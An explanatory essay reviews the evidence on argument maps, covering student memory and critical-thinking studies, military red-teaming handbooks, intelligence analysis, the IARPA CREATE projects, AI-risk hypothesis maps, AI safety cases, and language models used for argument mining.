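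To check whether diagrams just look clever, Cullen and Sharma rearranged the claims until the map no longer contained any argument. Opponents of the wall gave this jumbled map an average of 3.6 and supporters gave it 4.8, much the same pattern as with prose, so the real map's effect apparently depended on its structure. This was a pilot that tested many outcomes and subgroups, so some of its findings could be flukes. Fairness to an opponent's argument also isn't the same as skill at analysing one.

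Dwyer and his supervisors at Galway, Hogan and Stewart, ran three memory experiments with first-year students who had attended one introductory lecture on mapping (*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, 2013). In two, students read an argument for 10 or 15 minutes, as text or as a map. In the other, everyone read the same text and then either filled in 12 blank boxes on a map, filled in 12 blank lines in an outline, or summarised the text on a blank page. The recall test listed claims from the argument, each followed by "because" or "but" and a space for the missing reason or objection.

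| Task | Top score | Average with a map | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 30 claims in a lecture hall | 28 | 7.97 | 5.80 (text) |
| Read 30 claims alone in a booth | 28 | 6.18 | 4.29 (text) |
| Read 30 claims on a new topic | 24 | 10.83 | 7.76 (text) |
| The same, a week later | 24 | 7.58 | 6.28 (text) |
| Read 50 claims | 24 | 6.47 | 5.26 (text) |
| The same, a week later | 24 | 4.05 | 3.94 (text) |
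| Fill in a map, fill in an outline or summarise | 24 | 9.42 | 7.76 (outline), 4.84 (summary) |

Students did reliably better with maps than with text when they took the test straight away. The test may have favoured maps, since its items gave a claim followed by "because" and a blank, which is much like a map with an empty box. A week later, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, although about 30% of the students hadn't come back.

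The maps' advantage was about three points with 30 claims and just over one point with 50, though the difference between those advantages wasn't statistically significant. Dwyer and colleagues had predicted that maps would help most with large arguments, as they should if they relieve memory, so the results don't fit that idea well. In an earlier experiment, from 2010, the same researchers had found that maps beat text on recall whether or not they were in colour, so colour didn't seem to be essential.

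The first experiment also included a comprehension test, in which students decided whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the main claim that computers can think. Map readers averaged about 6.6 correct and text readers about 7.2, but the difference wasn't significant, and guessing would get 6 on average. Students took the test after handing back their materials, so it didn't measure whether maps help while people are looking at them. The results still show that people can remember more of an argument's claims without understanding any better how they fit together.

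The comparison with outlines is the most useful for isolating the diagram's effect, because an outline shows the same levels as a map without the boxes and arrows. Students who filled in maps recalled more on average than those who filled in outlines, but Dwyer and colleagues report that the difference wasn't significant after they adjusted for verbal and spatial ability. I wouldn't take that as clear evidence of no effect, because the raw gap is about 0.45 standard deviations and would be barely significant in an ordinary t-test on the published averages. It seems safer to say that hierarchy helped a lot and that boxes and arrows might have added something.

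Dwyer's thesis contains a similar comparison for critical thinking. For six weeks, psychology students attended two hours a week of recorded lectures and exercises. Both groups heard the same voiceover, but one worked with maps and the other with outlines. A control group took only the tests. After adjusting for starting scores, Dwyer found no significant difference between the three groups' final overall scores on the CCTST. The mapping group finished with 51% of the questions right, the outline group with 50% and the controls with 43%, but the controls had also started lowest.

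Both trained groups beat the controls on the inductive reasoning part of the test, and the two groups combined beat them on analysis and evaluation. The map and outline groups didn't differ significantly anywhere on the test. That is evidence against a large benefit from the diagram, but it can't exclude a moderate one. Dwyer had calculated that he needed about 40 students per group, and only 81 of the 134 who started finished the study. Van Gelder could also object that 12 hours isn't much practice. In a later study, Dwyer found that students on an online mapping course outperformed controls on overall critical thinking, but those controls took no critical-thinking course at all, so the gain may not have come from the maps.

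There is also little evidence so far that maps help in group work. *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students' argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer (2014) of computer programs that help students argue with each other about a subject they are learning. Argument maps improved the quality of students' arguments by 0.17 standard deviations, but this result came from only two studies and wasn't significant. Collaboration scripts, which tell each student what to do and when, had an effect of 0.91 across five studies. The difference between the two methods wasn't statistically reliable, so this is weak evidence that scripts are better. The result for scripts does suggest that students can learn to argue well with plenty of structure and no maps.

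### Recent reviews

More studies have appeared since, but most are small. Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025), in *Charting the field*, reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, found in a February 2024 search. Of these, 26 had fewer than 50 participants. They class 34 as quasi-experiments, but that label probably covers several designs, because they have no category for randomised experiments even though they include those by Dwyer and colleagues. In 16 studies, the researchers either didn't train students to use the mapping tool or didn't mention doing so.

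Chang and colleagues survey the existing research but don't pool the results into an average effect. For instance, they list Harrell's 2008 and 2011 studies of argument diagramming among those that used achievement tests, but don't give her findings. They think mapping is likely to be effective in limited, controlled teaching settings, but say that small samples and inconsistent tests make it hard to generalise.

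John Nesbit and Qing Liu published a systematic review of argument mapping in higher education in 2025. Narra's *Pedagogic Applications of Argument Maps to Enhance Critical Thinking* (2026) cites it to support teaching with maps, but Narra's own evidence is favourable feedback from students in Finland, with no comparison group. Liu also leads a project, funded in 2024, to gather and assess every available study of argument visualisation, according to Simon Fraser University's *Research in the Learning Sciences* (2025).

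Crudele and Raffaghelli (2026), in *Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking*, followed 17 students in Padua, all of whom used ChatGPT. Five also mapped ordinary texts, five mapped multimedia texts, and seven had no maps. The students who mapped multimedia texts improved most, but those with only ChatGPT did better than those who mapped ordinary texts. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so one or two unusual students could have changed the order.

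## Argument maps in intelligence, military and AI-risk work

Intelligence analysts and military planners have to find faults in their own side's arguments, often with little time and incomplete evidence, whereas students in mapping courses practise mostly on other people's arguments. Armed forces call this red teaming, which means challenging an organisation's plans and assumptions before an enemy or bad luck exposes their weaknesses. Their handbooks recommend argument mapping or a similar technique, but that isn't evidence that it works.

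### What the military handbooks recommend

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) sets out argument mapping in 13 steps. Readers start from a plan's recommendations and work backwards, writing each point on a sticky note. They label each note as an assumption (accepted without proof), an assertion (based on fact), a deduction or a conclusion. They then arrange the notes in a flow diagram that ends at the main conclusion, and pick out any "orphans" that connect to nothing. They mark the faults in red, trace each one to the conclusions it affects, and list the information they would need to repair the argument.

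Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan recommends sending a convoy by the coast road. The recommendation rests on the deduction that the coast road is safer than the inland one, which rests on the assertion that nobody has attacked a convoy on the coast road for a month. Someone drawing the map might ask how many convoys used the road that month. If none did, the assertion is true but the deduction doesn't follow from it, so the recommendation is unsupported.

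This diagram differs from the maps taught at Melbourne. Its labels separate facts from assumptions, which ordinary maps don't always do, but it has no label for objections or rebuttals. It can therefore be used to check whether a plan's reasoning is coherent, but it leaves out the case against the plan. The Ministry lists mapping among its slower techniques, which can take several hours and which it thinks a separate red team should carry out.

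The Ministry says that mapping makes gaps and inconsistencies easier to see, but cites no test of this. Elsewhere in the handbook it cites experiments, such as Stanley Milgram's on obedience to authority, that show how people go wrong but not whether mapping helps. The preface does describe the handbook as a practical manual rather than an academic treatment. The handbook replaced a January 2013 guide mainly about independent red teams. WiredGov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), an April notice, still recommends it to both civilian and military readers.

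The US Army's handbooks come from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, its red-teaming school at Fort Leavenworth. Three editions don't list argument mapping in their contents. They teach "argument deconstruction", a list of questions adapted from a textbook by Browne and Keeley. In version 6, the *Red Team Handbook* (2012), readers identify an argument's issue, reasons and conclusion. They then look for vague words, conflicts of values, hidden assumptions, weak evidence, rival causes and missing information, with a list of 17 fallacies to help. Version 7, the *Red Teaming Handbook*, has much the same questions and adds definitions of "premise" and "thesis". In version 9, again called the *Red Team Handbook*, the questions form a numbered list of 16, and the school suggests that readers also try them on their own arguments.

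Some of these questions cover things a map can easily leave out, such as whether an author has given a percentage without the number behind it. But a map is mainly for working out which reasons depend on each other, and someone could answer all 16 questions without doing that.

The school doesn't cite a test of argument deconstruction either. In the 2012 edition, it says it based each revision on what users reported had worked in the field. In version 7, it says its approach has "proven effective" in units from brigades to the Joint Staff, but cites no study. User reports are useful, particularly for identifying techniques to drop because nobody can use them. They can't show that staff reasoned better, because people often like a technique that makes no difference to their conclusions.

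### The case for mapping in intelligence analysis

Johansson's *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* (2024) is the fullest recent discussion for analysts. She notes that training programmes at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency have included mapping, and compares how different textbooks describe it. She thinks mapping mainly helps with four of the official standards that American analysts have to meet: separating intelligence from the analyst's own assumptions, considering alternatives, arguing logically and making accurate judgments.

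The most plausible benefit of argument maps is that they help expose assumptions. An analyst who writes "the missing equipment was probably stolen" may be reporting what a source said or drawing a conclusion from a damaged lock. On a map, the analyst has to put the support for the claim beneath it, so a colleague can see which it is. Two analysts who disagree about the conclusion can also look for the specific box they disagree on, and a junior analyst may find it easier to question a box than to contradict a senior colleague.

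Randolph Pherson and Richards Heuer, whose textbook on analytic techniques Johansson discusses at length, go further and suggest that mapping helps analysts avoid ignoring base rates, reading too much into small samples and confusing correlation with causation. Mapping could help with base rates if the analyst thinks to add the missing one as a premise. But the notation doesn't prompt this, and a neat map without a base rate may look complete.

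Pherson and Heuer give an eight-step procedure. The analyst writes the leading hypothesis at the top and adds reasons, objections and rebuttals below, with lines in the same colours as Rationale's. They say that an objection with no rebuttal suggests a flaw in the argument, and that if a reason can be rebutted, "the argument is without merit". Johansson finds the colours convoluted and worries that they give false security. She also asks whether "the argument" here means the whole map or a single box. This matters because a hypothesis with three independent reasons can survive the loss of one. Like Dung's calculation, the rule about unanswered objections doesn't account for how weak an objection is.

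Johansson wants each map to have only one main claim. She would have analysts with several hypotheses first choose one, using a method such as analysis of competing hypotheses, and then map the case for it. To compare the hypotheses with this method, analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They mark where the evidence conflicts with a hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts.

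That keeps the map clear, but it means analysts already favour one hypothesis when they start mapping. Pherson and Heuer say that mapping the favoured hypothesis increases confidence in both analyses, but more confidence is only an improvement if the hypothesis is right.

Johansson's article is conceptual, and she reports no before-and-after scores for analysts who learned to map. Results for analysis of competing hypotheses, a related technique, are a reason for caution, because the case for it had seemed about as good as the case for maps does now. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who hadn't. The trained analysts were better at assessing how useful each piece of information was, but their probability judgments were slightly less accurate. Making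 the analysts' probabilities add up properly and then averaging them across people cut the average error by 61%.

### Should the boxes have numbers?

Some researchers want analysts to assign probabilities to the boxes in a map and calculate how likely the main claim is. Johansson thinks this could work for some boxes but would mislead if applied to all of them, because they contain different kinds of claims. Analysts could give a probability for "The equipment was probably stolen", but it isn't clear what 70% would mean for a value judgment such as "It would be wrong to search the workers' homes".

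She also doubts the numbers themselves. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a warehouse theft at 10%, then learns that the lock is damaged. The analyst estimates that a theft would leave the lock damaged 90% of the time, and that it would be damaged 5% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 such cases there would be 100 thefts, 90 of them with damaged locks, and 900 cases without a theft, 45 of them with damaged locks. The chance of theft, given the damage, is therefore 90 out of 135, or 67%. But the 5% is a guess, and if it should have been 20% because the lock was old, the chance of theft falls to 90 out of 270, or 33%.

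A good reply to this is that the guess was there all along. An analyst who writes "probably stolen" also relies on some view about old locks, but her readers can't see it. Johansson cites work by Dhami and Mandel, who argue that the benefits of numbers outweigh their drawbacks and that people can state the numbers as loosely as they like. Johansson's more practical worry is that this kind of calculation is hard to teach. One team in a large American research programme tried to teach it to novices.

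### The CREATE experiments

IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called CREATE. From 2017 it paid four university teams to build and test software that would help groups reason together. Two of the teams were in Melbourne. Van Gelder helped to lead SWARM at the University of Melbourne, and BARD was based at Monash.

SWARM didn't require maps, which may be surprising given who was involved. In the team's method, called "contending analyses", members of a group wrote their own analyses of a problem in ordinary prose, commented on each other's and rated them. The group then improved the best one until it was ready to submit. The team wanted to keep people engaged and build on the ways they already reasoned, and a compulsory notation would have made both harder. Students at Melbourne needed weeks of practice to map well, which is a lot to ask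 of a busy analyst or a volunteer.

*Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform, without drawing argument maps, with reports the analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. The platform reports were better reasoned by 1.37 standard deviations (Glass's Δ, which uses the standard deviation of the comparison group alone), a large effect. This measures the quality of reports, not the skill of individuals, so it isn't comparable with the gains from student courses. It also reflects the combined effect of software, teamwork and method, and a well-reasoned report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

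BARD used much more structure. Its users built Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each box is something that could be true or false, such as "someone stole the equipment", and each arrow means that one thing affects how likely another is. Users entered probabilities like those in the warehouse example, and the software did the arithmetic. The arrows stand for influences in the world, unlike the lines on an argument map. For group work, BARD followed the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own.

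In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 people to work alone or in teams using BARD, giving 58 individuals and 25 teams. The individuals had Google's office software and could use pen-and-paper techniques. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks, and the BARD teams did better on each, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

Those are very large effects, but the comparison favoured BARD in two ways. Teams of six to nine people competed against people working alone, and groups often do better on problems with a right answer. The researchers had also written the problems to test for errors in probabilistic reasoning that a Bayesian network is good at preventing. In an earlier experiment by the same project, people who used the networks on their own beat a control group by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the diagrams and calculations seem to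 help with this kind of problem even without a team. But intelligence questions rarely come with enough information to calculate an answer, and the experiments can't show how well BARD would do on those.

### Maps made by groups

Some groups start their maps from a question instead of a contention. In the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970, people write down an issue, such as how to reduce deaths from heroin, then the possible answers, then arguments for and against each answer. Safe injecting rooms would be one answer among several, so nobody has to defend a recommendation before hearing the alternatives. Jeff Conklin turned this into dialogue mapping, in which a facilitator draws the map on a shared screen during a meeting. He describes a group at the power company Southern California Edison that used the method for about ten years.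 That is decent evidence that people found it worth the effort, but there was no comparison with ordinary meetings. Kialo, a public debating site that opened in 2017, starts from a thesis instead, with pros and cons branching below it. Users vote on how much each one matters, but the votes reflect users' opinions of an argument, which may have little to do with its quality. Researchers have often used Kialo's debates to train software, but that work doesn't test whether taking part improves reasoning.

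### Maps of AI risk

People who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about why, which makes it hard to agree on what research to do. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed how disputed hypotheses connect to possible futures and research programmes. One hypothesis is that advanced AI will pursue its own goals, and another is that its abilities will jump suddenly. Readers can follow the arrows to see why someone who expects a sudden jump might favour different research from someone who doesn't. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) expanded this into a much larger model, and its 2022 summary report describes a first software version that accepts probability estimates. Two people could enter their own estimates and see which disagreements change the answer most, though many of the estimates would be guesses about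 technology that doesn't exist yet. Both projects were meant to improve discussion, but neither publication reports a test of whether they did.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation have written them for decades, often with diagrams that run from a main claim down to the evidence. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues (2024) sketch one for the claim that an AI model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The diagram shows which test results support which claim, and that the argument depends on the testers having drawn out the model's full abilities. They didn't test whether reviewers who used the template made better decisions. Experience in aviation gives some reason to worry. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14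 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

### Maps drawn by language models

Drawing argument maps by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the task, which they call argument mining, with language models. They usually measure accuracy by comparing a program's labels with people's labels for the same texts. In *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) gave two open models pairs of statements from ten datasets and asked whether one supported or attacked the other. With a few examples in the prompt, the models clearly beat the best earlier system. In *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025) gave several open models extra training on student essays,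 medical abstracts and public comments about debt collection. The models improved on previous results for identifying both the type of each claim and the links between claims.

These models are now well behind the best ones, so accuracy today is probably higher. But tests that use pairs of ready-made statements don't measure the difficult job of dividing prose into claims, on which careful people disagree. Datasets like these also mostly cover what a text states, so a program could label every sentence in the editorial about injecting rooms correctly without finding its weak point, which was a premise the writer had left out.

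Even a perfect map would only be useful if it helped the person reading it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 people to look for errors in a language model's step-by-step reasoning, which the model had laid out in one of four ways:

| Format | Errors detected |
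|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% |
| Interactive program code | 82.5% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% |

The diagram did best, gaining twelve points over ordinary text, but interactive text alone accounted for about seven of them. The diagram itself added about five, which fits the earlier comparisons of maps with outlines. These diagrams showed the steps towards an answer rather than reasons for and against a disputed claim. A closer test of argument maps would give people a real controversy, either as prose or as a map drawn by a model, and include a few wrong links in some of the maps to see whether anybody noticed.
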